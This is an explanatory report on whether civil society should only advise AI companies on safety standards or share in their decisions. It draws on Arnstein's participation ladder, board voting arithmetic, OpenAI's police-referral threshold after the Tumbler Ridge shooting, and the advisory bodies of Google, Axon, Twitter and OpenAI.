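# Civil society participation in AI safety standards: advice to companies or a share in their decisions

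## What are AI safety standards, and who writes them?

AI safety standards are written, shared rules for testing, releasing, monitoring and managing AI systems to limit the harm they do. A standard might require a developer to find out, before release, whether a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, or set a deadline for telling a regulator about a serious accident. National delegations negotiate some standards at international standards bodies, governments convene experts to draft others, groups of companies publish their own, and leading AI developers keep internal documents on the risks they test for. Many of those who write standards ask for the views of civil society, meaning people and groups outside government and industry who act on public concerns, but few give it a vote.

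### Standards, codes of practice and safety frameworks

The word "standard" has a narrow meaning and a loose one. In the narrow sense, a standard is a document that provides rules or guidelines for many users to apply repeatedly, and that has both the consensus of its drafters and the approval of a recognised body. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) share this definition, and the entry *standard* (2013) in Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary, gives it in full. A company's own written testing procedure, however good, is not a standard in this sense, because nobody outside the company has agreed to it and no recognised body has approved it.

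The looser meaning, used by the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli, covers any rule from an expert body that sets the quality or performance of a practice or product, whether by law or only in practice. Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, cite both definitions but use the narrow one, since the loose one covers too many kinds of document to analyse together. The loose sense is more useful for examining who has a share in making the rules, because a company's internal document can determine whether a model is released to the public, while most firms have yet to adopt the formal standards that exist. This report therefore uses "AI safety standard" in the loose sense and "formal standard" for a document from an official standards body.

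Formal standards on AI have so far dealt largely with vocabulary and method. For example, section 5.15.9 of ISO/IEC 22989:2022, "AI bias and fairness", explains what those terms mean so that engineers and auditors in different countries can use them the same way. A companion document, ISO/IEC TS 12791:2024, covers the sources of bias in an AI system, statistics for measuring it and methods for reducing it.

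A code of practice sets out how firms can meet a duty, often one that a law states only in general terms. The main example in AI is the European Union's code for general-purpose models, which helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Measure 1.4 of its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*) requires a company that signs to give the regulator, the European AI Office, unredacted access to its safety framework within five business days of confirming it. The office can easily check whether the company has done so.

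A safety framework is a document in which a company states which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches its "High" capability threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. "High" means that the model could amplify existing routes to severe harm. OpenAI itself decides what is sufficient. The clause may also change, because Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the framework after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for cyberattack capability.

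Codes and frameworks overlap. The EU code commits its signatories to having a framework and lists what it must contain. Signatories must state in it whether outside actors influence the decision to go ahead with a model and, if so, by what process. A company that gives outside actors no influence can meet this requirement by saying so.

### Four places where the rules get written

**Official standards bodies.** The most established work on AI takes place in SC 42, a joint subcommittee of ISO and the IEC, where national delegations negotiate the text and vote as equals. The standards are voluntary until a legislature or regulator refers to them. The EU is doing this with standards from its own regional bodies, and companies that follow them will be legally presumed to comply with the AI Act. The public record seldom shows which organisations proposed a standard or helped draft it, which is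 partly why Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts. Reading the finished text also costs money because ISO and the IEC fund themselves by selling their standards, as *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) points out.

For **government-led codes**, a public authority convenes the drafters and then judges their work. Independent experts wrote the EU code, and the European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed that it was adequate. Signing is voluntary, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, but the duties in the AI Act bind companies either way, so those that don't sign must show compliance some other way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. The United States has nothing as detailed. In the White House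 Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies agreed to regulate themselves under terms that were "morally binding" but had no legal force.

**Industry bodies.** Associations such as the Frontier Model Forum, which leading AI developers founded, and the engineering consortium MLCommons publish guidance, technical reports and benchmarks. Roberts and Ziosi observe that these documents often do much the same job as formal standards. Members write and approve them, and are bound by them only as far as they have agreed to be. A stricter arrangement may follow. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the three companies plan a self-regulatory organisation, which an industry funds to write and enforce rules for its own members.

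**The companies' internal documents** are the fourth place where standards are written. Here the same company drafts a rule, approves it, applies it and can change it. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders reviews a model's safeguards and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership then makes the final decision, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated member of staff, the Responsible Scaling Officer, propose changes to the policy. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees separate from the ordinary shareholders.

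Anthropic calls its policy voluntary and has revised it often, issuing nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. The July version was still in force when Anthropic (2026) last updated the policy's web page on 2 December. In earlier versions, Anthropic committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. In the current version, it separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally. Its reason is that a careful developer who paused alone might let careless ones take the lead. That reason may be persuasive, but Anthropic did not need anyone outside the company to agree to the change.

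### What civil society is, and what it knows

*AI Governance* (2025), a report by the French think tank Renaissance Numérique, acknowledges that "civil society" is an ambiguous term. It uses the term for non-governmental organisations, advocacy groups, social movements, trade unions and individuals, including academics and whistleblowers, who operate independently of the state and business. These groups and individuals have little in common except their independence, and they can tell a company quite different things.

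Advocacy groups know the law and how to build a case from many people's separate complaints. In 2020 a coalition that included the American Civil Liberties Union sued the facial-recognition company Clearview AI under Illinois privacy law. Some groups also do technical work. AI Forensics and Amnesty International investigated how TikTok's recommendations might affect teenagers' health and published their findings in November 2023. The European Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok three months later, though the timing alone does not prove that the report prompted them.

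Academics bring research methods and the freedom to publish results that a company would rather not see. Consumer organisations hear complaints about many firms' products, so they can spot a fault that each firm takes for an isolated case. Trade unions learn from their members how scheduling and monitoring tools affect their working day, which may differ from what the vendor intended.

Affected communities are the people who bear the effects of an AI system, whether or not they use it or belong to any organisation. The Dutch tax authority, for example, introduced a fraud-detection system that later proved to discriminate. Someone wrongly flagged by such a system knows something about its errors that its designers may not find in their data. This knowledge is also the hardest to collect. Renaissance Numérique gives several reasons: the people affected by an insurance model are not those affected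 by a military one, the same surveillance tool threatens different minorities in different countries, and every new use of AI creates a new group of people to find. Most of these groups have no office or spokesperson.

Civil society groups can have useful knowledge without having influence over the text of a standard. At a workshop that Renaissance Numérique held in Brussels in 2024, participants divided rule-making into five stages: setting the agenda, drafting, validating, implementing and reviewing. They judged that civil society has the most room to act at the beginning, when it can campaign, and at the end, when it can publish criticism. It has the least at validation, when the text is approved or rejected. These are participants' impressions rather than measurements, and they noted exceptions, since NGOs can vote directly in some standards work. They also thought that formal standard-setting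 can be closed even at the agenda stage, when the discussion is private.

### Boards, directors' duties and public benefit corporations

A company's board of directors has final authority over its decisions. Shareholders ordinarily elect the directors, who appoint and dismiss the chief executive, approve the largest decisions, such as a merger or the sale of the business, and supervise the executives who run everything else. Executives normally decide whether an AI model is ready for release, but a board can reserve that decision for itself. Anthropic's policy does this only when the case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that competitors' models create much of the danger anyway. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must then both explicitly approve the company's risk report. Otherwise the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide.

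Directors owe a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves properly before deciding, and a duty of loyalty, which forbids them to put their own interests first. In Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, they owe these duties to the corporation and its shareholders, not to users or to workers whose jobs the product eliminates. Users and workers may have other remedies, such as a claim for injury or a complaint to a regulator, but they cannot sue a director for failing to weigh their interests.

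A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit that it must pursue. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is to make AI that people can steer, interpret and use safely, according to the website that carries *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei. Delaware law requires directors of public benefit corporations to balance shareholders' financial interests against the named benefit and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. This gives directors a legal basis for accepting lower profits for the sake of safety.

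The public benefit corporation form gives outsiders much less power than its name suggests. Only shareholders with a minimum holding can sue to enforce the balancing requirement, and the statute rules out any duty to other people on account of the public benefit. The form alone therefore gives an affected community no board seat and no legal claim. Formal power over a release would have to come from another source, such as a special provision in the charter, a contract or a new law.

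### The dispute

People disagree about whether civil society should have a share in decisions about AI safety standards. One side holds that those who bear the risks should help write the rules. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, argues that a handful of executives and officials with every incentive to accelerate are settling high-stakes questions in private, and that legitimate governance has to be representative, transparent and accountable. Austin cites a poll in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if these slowed AI development, though a panel of disinterested engineers might provide that independence without any civil society members. The other side replies that these decisions need expertise, confidentiality and speed. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* rates a globally inclusive process high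 on legitimacy but low on both expertise and responsiveness. Those ratings are the paper's own judgement and concern the number of countries involved, not the presence of civil society, but the same concern applies to civil society participation. ISO and the IEC typically revise a standard every five years, and AI changes greatly in that time. On confidentiality, Anthropic reserves the right to redact its published risk reports to protect trade secrets and personal privacy, to obey the law, and to withhold details that someone could use to cause harm.

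The last of those reasons is hard to dismiss, because a full account of how a model might help build a weapon is itself dangerous. But it is a weaker argument for excluding outsiders altogether. Anthropic's policy provides for external reviewers in some circumstances. They read a nearly complete report, keep sensitive details confidential and publish their criticism, but they cannot stop a release.

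## What separates consultation from a structured role?

A company can truthfully say that outsiders took part in a safety decision whether they answered a survey, read a confidential report or cast the deciding vote. Three terms distinguish these roles. In discretionary consultation, a company asks outsiders for their views when it chooses and has no duty to answer or act on them. In structured participation, a written rule fixes who takes part and when, what they see and how the company must respond. Participants may or may not have a vote. An integral role is structured participation inside the company's governance that carries a decision right, meaning formal power to approve, block, appoint or compel.

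### Arnstein's ladder

The best-known attempt to rank forms of participation comes from American city planning. In the late 1960s the federal Model Cities programme paid cities to draw up plans for their poorest neighbourhoods, and its rules required them to give residents access to the decision-making. Sherry Arnstein's 1969 article *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* used eight rungs to rank the participation residents were given. Arnstein had been the programme's chief adviser on participation and thought most of it was a sham.

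| Rung | Arnstein's grouping | One of her examples |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Citizen power | An Alabama farmers' cooperative runs on a federal grant under a board that its members elect |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizen power | New Haven residents hold 11 of 21 board seats and most of the planning money |
| 6. Partnership | Citizen power | Philadelphia residents hold 5 of 11 seats, and no plan goes forward until the city has settled its differences with them |
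| 5. Placation | Tokenism | Officials put a few hand-picked poor residents on a board where the other members can outvote them |
| 4. Consultation | Tokenism | New Haven officials ask for a show of hands on a proposal they have already written |
| 3. Informing | Tokenism | Black residents in Providence ask why the white district gets four of six playgrounds, and an official replies with costs per square foot |
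| 2. Therapy | Non-participation | A father complains that a hospital sent his dying baby home, and the agency invites him to childcare classes |
| 1. Manipulation | Non-participation | Residents sign a proposal for a service centre without learning that it will only refer people to the old agencies |

Arnstein's central claim was that "citizen participation is a categorical term for citizen power". She meant that people participate only to the extent that they help decide how officials share information, set goals and spend money. Without a shift in power, officials can claim to have considered every side while only some sides benefit.

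Cities seldom gave up that power willingly. Of the first 75 in the programme, only about 15 shared it to a significant degree, and all but one of those did so only after angry demands from residents. New Haven appears twice in the table because the show of hands, after a long history of similar meetings, led residents to demand control. Philadelphia wrote an application of more than 400 pages before it consulted anybody. When community leaders threatened a protest, they got a couple of weeks to read it. They wrote their own section on participation, which the city submitted word for word. Arnstein expected big business to face the same demands next.

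### What the ladder gets wrong

Arnstein pointed out several weaknesses in her own ladder. Neither the powerful nor the powerless are a single bloc, and a realistic ladder might need 150 rungs with less sharp divisions between them. Disagreement among the powerless is a particular problem for anyone who wants to give "the community" a vote. In *The urban right to AI*, a thesis that treats participation in city AI systems as a form of power, Mushkani (2026) asked small groups of Montreal residents to judge photographs of streets. They agreed more about some visible features than about how inclusive a street was, and structured discussion narrowed only some of their differences.

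The ladder also implies a value judgement. Ibercivis, a citizen-science organisation, objects on a training page that the ladder makes full citizen control the ideal and treats everything below it as a failing. The objection seems right, because more control isn't always better. Arnstein listed the arguments against community control: it can cost more, work less efficiently, clash with professional standards, reward opportunists, and leave residents in charge of a programme with too little money to succeed. She took these arguments seriously but gave at least as much weight to the reply that everything else had failed.

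One of her cases shows a low rung working well. Planners in Denver assumed that poor residents needed consumer education because local shopkeepers overcharged them. The residents explained that the same shopkeepers gave credit and were often the only people nearby who would cash a welfare cheque. Planners and residents then agreed to drop the lessons and set up credit institutions. This was consultation, four rungs below citizen control. It changed the plan because the residents knew something the planners didn't and the planners were willing to listen. If the planners had been less willing, the residents could not have done much about it.

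Taking a seat with a vote also has drawbacks. Members need time and technical knowledge, they share the blame for bad decisions, and they may have to keep secrets that an outside campaigner would publish. An advocacy group could reasonably decide it is more useful as a critic.

For AI companies, the bigger problem is that the ladder has only one dimension. The external reviewers in Anthropic's policy can see a nearly complete risk report but have no vote, while a director from outside the company might have a vote but see only what executives put in the board papers. It isn't clear which ranks higher, and knowing would be of little use because each lacks something different.

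### Seven tests

It is more informative to ask about each kind of influence separately.

1. Who sets the agenda? At the New Haven meeting, 300 people could say whether they favoured a health clinic, but the officials had chosen the questions. An AI company that asks how to word a rule has already decided that there will be a rule and that the company will write it.

2. What information do outsiders see? Surveys in poor neighbourhoods repeatedly found that mothers most wanted playgrounds. Most of those mothers did not know what else was on offer, and Arnstein suspected that playgrounds would have dropped down the list had they known that free health insurance was a possibility.

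3. Do outsiders come in before or after someone has framed the decision? People who see a finished draft usually end up discussing its wording. Those who arrive earlier can argue that the draft answers the wrong question.

4. Do they have a voice, a vote or a veto? A voice is the right to speak, a vote counts towards the total, and a veto stops a decision whatever the total.

5. Must the company answer in writing? A written answer does not oblige a company to agree. It does put the company's reasons on record, where others can check them and compare them with what it does next.

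6. Who appoints, pays and dismisses the outsiders? Philadelphia's residents' council received more than $20,000 a month, which paid its leaders $7 a meeting and employed its own planners and organisers. The money came through a contract with the city agency that the council was supposed to hold to account, so even this arrangement was only partly independent.

7. What can they do if the company ignores them? They might publish a dissent, appeal to a regulator, delay the decision or go to court. An adviser who can only resign has one card to play, and the company may be glad to see it played.

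The answers don't add up to a score. A vote may give little influence to a member who sees no information, while good information and a published reply can give some influence to a panel without votes. For all seven questions, it also matters whether the company can change the answer by itself. Arnstein's test for partnership was that neither side could alter the ground rules alone once they had agreed on them. A company that shares its data and replies to every comment is still engaged in discretionary consultation if it can stop next month without breaking any rule.

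### When a seat carries no power

Voting power depends on the number of votes a decision needs as well as on the number of seats that outsiders hold. Suppose a board has *n* seats, a proposal needs *q* votes to pass, and outsiders hold *k* seats. If all the outsiders vote against it, the proposal can win at most *n − k* votes. They can therefore block it only if

*n − k < q*.

A blocking minority is a group too small to pass a decision but large enough to stop one. On a board of nine with three outsiders, the other six members can pass a decision on their own if it needs five votes. If it needs seven, they need at least one outsider's vote, so the three outsiders can block it if they all oppose it.

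| Votes needed on a board of nine | Outsiders needed to block | Outsiders needed to pass a proposal alone |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 7 | 3 | 7 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 |

When a decision needs five votes, three outsiders can affect the outcome only if the six insiders disagree. If the insiders split four to two, for example, neither side has five votes and the outsiders decide the matter. But executives who dislike an open split can settle their differences before the meeting, which leaves the outsiders without this influence.

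The seven-vote rule also helps outsiders less than it appears to. Any three members can block a proposal, including three executives, so the rule favors the status quo. It helps outsiders a lot when they want to keep an existing rule, but they need four insiders to vote with them to pass a new one.

The calculation assumes that the outsiders vote together, that everyone attends and that the size of the board stays the same. If the company adds one insider seat and keeps the seven-vote rule, the seven insiders can pass anything they like. A blocking minority is therefore secure only if the outsiders can also block changes to the board.

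The same arithmetic applies to Arnstein's two cities, Philadelphia and New Haven. Philadelphia's five residents could not have blocked anything under simple majority voting, because the other six members were a majority of the eleven-member board. Their power came from a separate rule that no plan could go forward until the city had settled its differences with them. New Haven's eleven residents were a majority of twenty-one and could both pass and block proposals. In both cities, however, federal law gave the elected council a final veto, so it could overrule even a board that residents controlled.

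### OpenAI's threshold for calling the police

AI companies have to decide when a user's conversations are alarming enough to report to the police. If the threshold is high, a company will sometimes not report a person who goes on to kill. If it is low, officers will go to the homes of people who were writing fiction or venting anger, and other users will learn that their conversations are not private.

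OpenAI's threshold became the subject of a public dispute after 10 February 2026, when an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The victims were two of the shooter's relatives, as well as five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 but had not told the police.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, explained that decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. She wrote that an automated system had detected the account and that human reviewers had then considered both a ban and a referral, but had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that the company's threshold required. She added that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack,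 and that it would refer the same account if it were discovered today. After the police named the shooter, the company found a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

British Columbia alleges, in a lawsuit filed in California in September, that members of the safety team recommended contacting the police and that chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders overruled them. O'Leary's letter does not mention this disagreement. The claim rests on whistleblowers who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal*, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), citing the *Guardian*. Survivors and witnesses are also suing OpenAI for negligence, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Altman has written to the town that he was "deeply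 sorry" the company did not alert the police, but this does not confirm that anyone overruled the safety team.

#### Discretionary consultation

OpenAI's approach so far has mostly been discretionary consultation. O'Leary wrote that mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts had helped to refine the criteria and that some of them now help to assess difficult cases. OpenAI's April policy, *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), adds civil liberties experts to the list. It mentions no vote for any of these experts and no duty for OpenAI to respond to their advice. The Next Web (2026) points out that the changes are voluntary and that OpenAI can reverse them at any time.

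The threshold did move, however, and OpenAI says experts helped to move it "several months" before O'Leary's letter of 26 February, which would put their work before the attack. Global News asked the company exactly when the new criteria took effect, after it had left similar questions unanswered the day before. The date matters because, if the criteria were already in force, the next question is whether anyone had applied them to accounts that OpenAI had banned under the old ones. According to Ernst, in *OpenAI makes changes to safeguard Canadians, says Solomon*, Solomon asked Altman in March to review previously flagged cases, and Altman confirmed that the company was doing so. A standing panel with a right to raise questions might have asked for such a review earlier, though it might equally not have thought of it.

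Solomon, a government minister who could threaten legislation, also had limited success. He complained that O'Leary's letter contained no detailed plan for carrying out its commitments, Global News reported. When he met Altman the following week, he obtained promises that closely resembled those already in the letter, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*. OpenAI agreed only to assess how it would include Canadian privacy, mental health and police experts in reviewing high-risk cases.

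Information was also hard to get. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said that OpenAI had refused to show the province the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). Solomon said in April that Canada's AI Safety Institute had gained access to all of the company's protocols and was writing a report (Narcity, *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols*). On 3 December a federal judge in California ordered OpenAI to release the chat logs, except for narrow redactions and the conversations about weapons and explosives. The lawsuits thus obtained information that requests had not, though only about one user and ten months after the attack.

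People can judge a threshold only if they know how it works across many cases. Rijo (2026) observes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI reported making more than 200 referrals that quarter but gave no baseline. To tell whether 200 is far too few or far too many, an outsider would need to know how many accounts human reviewers examined, how many they decided not to refer, and what the police found when they followed up. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, which could include those figures.

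#### Two other ways to make the same decision

The panel and the committee in this table are hypothetical, and show what the tests would mean for the referral threshold in practice.

| Test | OpenAI's consultation | A panel with a charter and no vote | A committee with outside votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda | OpenAI chooses the questions | The panel can require OpenAI to consider a question | Any two members can put a change to a vote |
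| Information | Whatever OpenAI shares | Numbers of flags, reviews and referrals, with anonymised examples | The same, plus any dissent from safety staff |
| Timing | When OpenAI asks | 60 days before a change takes effect | From the first draft |
| Power | Voice | Voice | Three votes of nine, with seven needed for a change |
| Written answer | No duty | Within 30 days, in public | Published reasons for each decision |
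| Appointment and pay | OpenAI selects its experts | Outside bodies nominate members for fixed terms, with fees set in advance | The same, and only the nominating body can remove a member |
| If ignored | Publicity, lobbying or a lawsuit | Publish the advice and the lack of a reply | Block the change |

The panel could make OpenAI explain, before a tragedy and not only after one, why no one called the police until a user had revealed a target, a method and a date. OpenAI would still decide which threshold to adopt. The panel would also have the figures that are missing for the 200 referrals. Because 60 days may be too long to wait when a threshold is plainly failing, the charter could let OpenAI make an urgent change at once and justify it to the panel afterwards.

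The committee would have real power, though perhaps not the kind that people in Tumbler Ridge would want most. Its three outsiders could stop OpenAI from quietly returning to the old criteria, but they would have needed the votes of four insiders to lower the threshold in June 2025. They could also have blocked the more flexible criteria, and some might have wanted to. Sharma has called for a legal duty on AI companies to report violent content to police. The law professor Michael Geist took the other side in a newspaper column and prefers more transparency instead (Geist, 2026, *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*). If one of the three seats went to a civil liberties lawyer and another to a bereaved parent, the outsiders might never vote together, and then they would have no blocking minority.

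Both bodies would do better to work on the general rule than on cases involving individual users. An imminent threat leaves no time for a vote, and every additional person who reads a private conversation makes it less private. Outsiders can later check how OpenAI applied the rule by reading anonymised cases.

Parliament could also take the decision away from the company by making reporting a legal duty. This would answer the objection of CIPPIC, a Canadian public-interest law clinic, that companies decide for themselves whether to report and face no enforceable consequences when they get it wrong. It would also bind OpenAI's competitors, which a panel or committee inside OpenAI could not do. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) sets out the constitutional questions raised by the federal online safety bill, including freedom of expression and protection from unreasonable searches.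 The bill regulates chatbot companies but did not require them to report violent content to police when Sharma commented on it in June, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). The culture minister told her that the government wanted guidelines on reporting instead.

None of this shows that outside participation would have prevented the attack. A panel or committee might have approved the June 2025 threshold, since the case for protecting users' privacy was as strong then as it is now. The threshold was also not the only weak point. The shooter evaded the ban with a second account, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny review team that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages. Newsday reported that police already knew the shooter from mental health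 contacts, and the public record does not show what they would have done with the new information in a referral.

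## What happens when AI companies ask outsiders for advice?

AI companies have asked outsiders for advice in two main ways. Some appoint a council of experts or organisations to comment on their plans. Others survey a large sample of the public and use the answers to revise the rules their models follow. Companies usually consult at their own discretion. Axon, which supplies police equipment, went a little further by promising to consult its ethics board, but it ignored the promise when the board's advice was inconvenient.

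### Google's nine-day council

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. Walker (2019), the company's president of global affairs, wrote in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* that the council would consider hard questions under Google's AI principles, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. Google chose all eight members, who included a philosopher, a machine-learning researcher, a former US deputy secretary of state and Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. They would meet four times that year, and Google would publish a summary of their discussions. Walker did not mention giving the council a vote or requiring Google to respond to its advice.

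Within a week, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti had declined his invitation and staff had petitioned against James, as Bloomberg's *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry* recounts. A group of employees called James's views "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant", according to Kowitt (2019), in *Google Workers Want Heritage Foundation President with ‘Anti-LGBTQ’ Views Off A.I. Council*. On 4 April Google ended the council, which had not yet met. Walker added a note to the original announcement saying that the council could not work as intended "in the current environment" and that Google would find other ways of getting outside opinions.

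The council never gave any advice, so its collapse is little evidence of whether Google would have listened. But a company that chooses every member can cause itself a lot of trouble, as Google did when it had to defend each choice alone, to its own staff and to outside critics. If outside bodies had nominated members, they would have shared that responsibility, though employees might have objected just as strongly to a Heritage Foundation nominee. Conservatives would probably have complained if the council had included none of them.

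### Axon's ethics board

Axon makes Tasers and body cameras for the police. Its AI ethics board consisted of a dozen academics, lawyers, activists and former law enforcement officials. They were advisers only, but the board's operating principles required Axon to consult them, according to Barry Friedman, the law professor who chaired it.

For about four years the arrangement worked fairly well. The board's first report, in 2019, advised that facial recognition was not reliable enough for body cameras. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, agreed that the technology raised "serious ethical concerns" and had technical limitations, as quoted in Malwarebytes' *Canadian police trialing facial recognition bodycams* (2025). The company kept it off the cameras. Members also credited the board with persuading Axon to withdraw a tool for collecting data from social media and to support legislation on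 number-plate readers, according to the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022). At the board's urging, Axon set up a separate coalition of community leaders to comment on its products.

The board then spent more than a year on Project ION, a proposal to mount a Taser on a drone. Axon wanted to test it in a small pilot, in which police would use the drone only where an officer might otherwise fire a gun. The members took seriously the possibility that this would save lives. They also knew that officers had used Tasers on children, elderly people and people under restraint, and a literature review they commissioned found mixed evidence on whether Tasers led officers to use force more often. According to the Policing Project's summary of the ex-members' later report, the majority concluded that written safeguards would not be enough because some police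 agencies fail to enforce their own policies.

In May 2022 the board voted 8–4 against the pilot. Members had also worked out conditions in case Axon went ahead anyway: the drone should never fire autonomously, officers should try to de-escalate first, and police agencies should get authorisation from legislators before using it.

A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Smith announced a much bigger plan. Axon would develop Taser drones for schools and other public places and use AI-powered surveillance to activate them. The board had never assessed that use. Friedman told The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) that he had "begged" Smith not to announce the plan without consulting the board.

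Nine of the twelve members resigned on 6 June. Since only eight had voted against the pilot, at least one of the nine must have supported it. The members therefore objected partly to how Axon had acted, and in their statement they complained that the company had bypassed its commitment to consult them. Smith replied that it was "unfortunate" that they had left before Axon could address their technical questions, according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*.

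The members' resignations led Axon to halt the project within a day, which the vote had not done. The halt was temporary. In April 2023 Axon wrote that it still saw opportunities for robots with "less-lethal" weapons, and in July it bought a Belgian drone maker. The company estimated that a drone could have replaced lethal force in 57% of fatal police shootings, but did not give The Markup the analysis behind the figure. It had not shipped any Taser drones by then and said the idea was at an early stage.

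The resignations also removed the people who had been examining the project. An Axon executive vice-president leads the board's replacement, the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, which advises on a limited number of products each year. When The Markup checked Axon's website in September 2023, the new council's reports and operating principles were not there, and the old board's reports seemed to have disappeared.

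The board's best-known success has since been undone as well. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began a trial of Axon body cameras with facial recognition, which the Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025) describes as limited. The system compares faces with those of 6,341 people whom the police have already flagged. Friedman told the Associated Press, in a story that the Sentinel Colorado carried, that Axon was going ahead without enough public debate, testing or expert vetting. Facial recognition may well have improved since 2019, and advice based on its unreliability should not bind a company forever, but nothing required Axon to show any improvement to the people who had raised the problem.

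### Twitter's Trust and Safety Council

Twitter set up its Trust and Safety Council in February 2016 with more than 40 organisations and later expanded it to about 100, including civil rights groups, child protection charities and suicide prevention organisations. Twitter invited the members, who volunteered their time and advised it on hate speech, harassment, child exploitation and self-harm. The members did not rule on individual posts and had no authority over the company's decisions. Most of their advice was private, so particular rules are hard to trace to it.

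Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. On 8 December, three members of its Trust and Safety Council resigned, saying that users' safety was declining. Four days later, shortly before the remaining members were due to meet company representatives, Twitter emailed them to say that it was dissolving the council. The Associated Press reported that the email said Twitter was reconsidering how best to bring in outside views. Musk had meanwhile amplified criticism of council members and Twitter's former managers for not doing enough about child sexual exploitation, so the members were taking some of the blame for decisions they had never had the power to make.

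Twitter's council lasted nearly seven years, much longer than Google's, and its size gave it a wider range of knowledge than eight or twelve experts could have. A new owner dissolved it anyway. An advisory body that depends on the goodwill of managers can end when those managers lose their jobs.

### OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI

OpenAI introduced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on 14 October 2025 to advise on healthy interactions between people and AI. OpenAI said the council would pose questions, hold recurring meetings and help define what "healthy" should mean for users of different ages (*Expert Council on Well-Being and AI*, 2025). OpenAI selected the members, who are mostly researchers in psychology, child development and digital health. It named eight at the launch, and its page listed six by June 2026. The company said "we remain responsible for the decisions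 we make".

OpenAI had already consulted several of these experts informally on parental controls for ChatGPT, including which controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager might be in distress. The company says their feedback shaped the tone of those messages. The council also contributed to Trusted Contact, a feature that lets adults nominate someone for OpenAI to notify if they seem to be in danger. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* also credits the American Psychological Association and a network of more than 260 physicians, so the council's own share of the work is impossible to measure.

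#### The dispute over adult mode

The council's most serious disagreement with OpenAI was over a plan to let verified adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. Chief executive Sam Altman announced the plan on X hours after the company introduced the council. When OpenAI briefed the members in January 2026, they unanimously objected, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. They argued that AI erotica could make users emotionally dependent and that minors would find a way to access it. One member, referring to people who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, warned of a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the council it meant to go ahead despite their concerns.

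OpenAI planned to keep minors from accessing erotica by using software to estimate users' ages, but the software had at times classified about 12% of minors as adults. With roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, that error rate would give about 12 million minors access, though not all of them would look for erotica.

OpenAI postponed the launch in early March but insisted that the feature was still coming. Later that month the *Financial Times* reported that the company had shelved it indefinitely. By then OpenAI had several reasons to drop it. Its engineers had found that models trained on sexual material also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were hard to filter out, and some staff thought that the product did not fit the company's mission. Investors questioned the risk to OpenAI's reputation for a "relatively small upside", which may have been the decisive objection,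 according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) adds that investors were nervous because Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, had generated child sexual abuse material.

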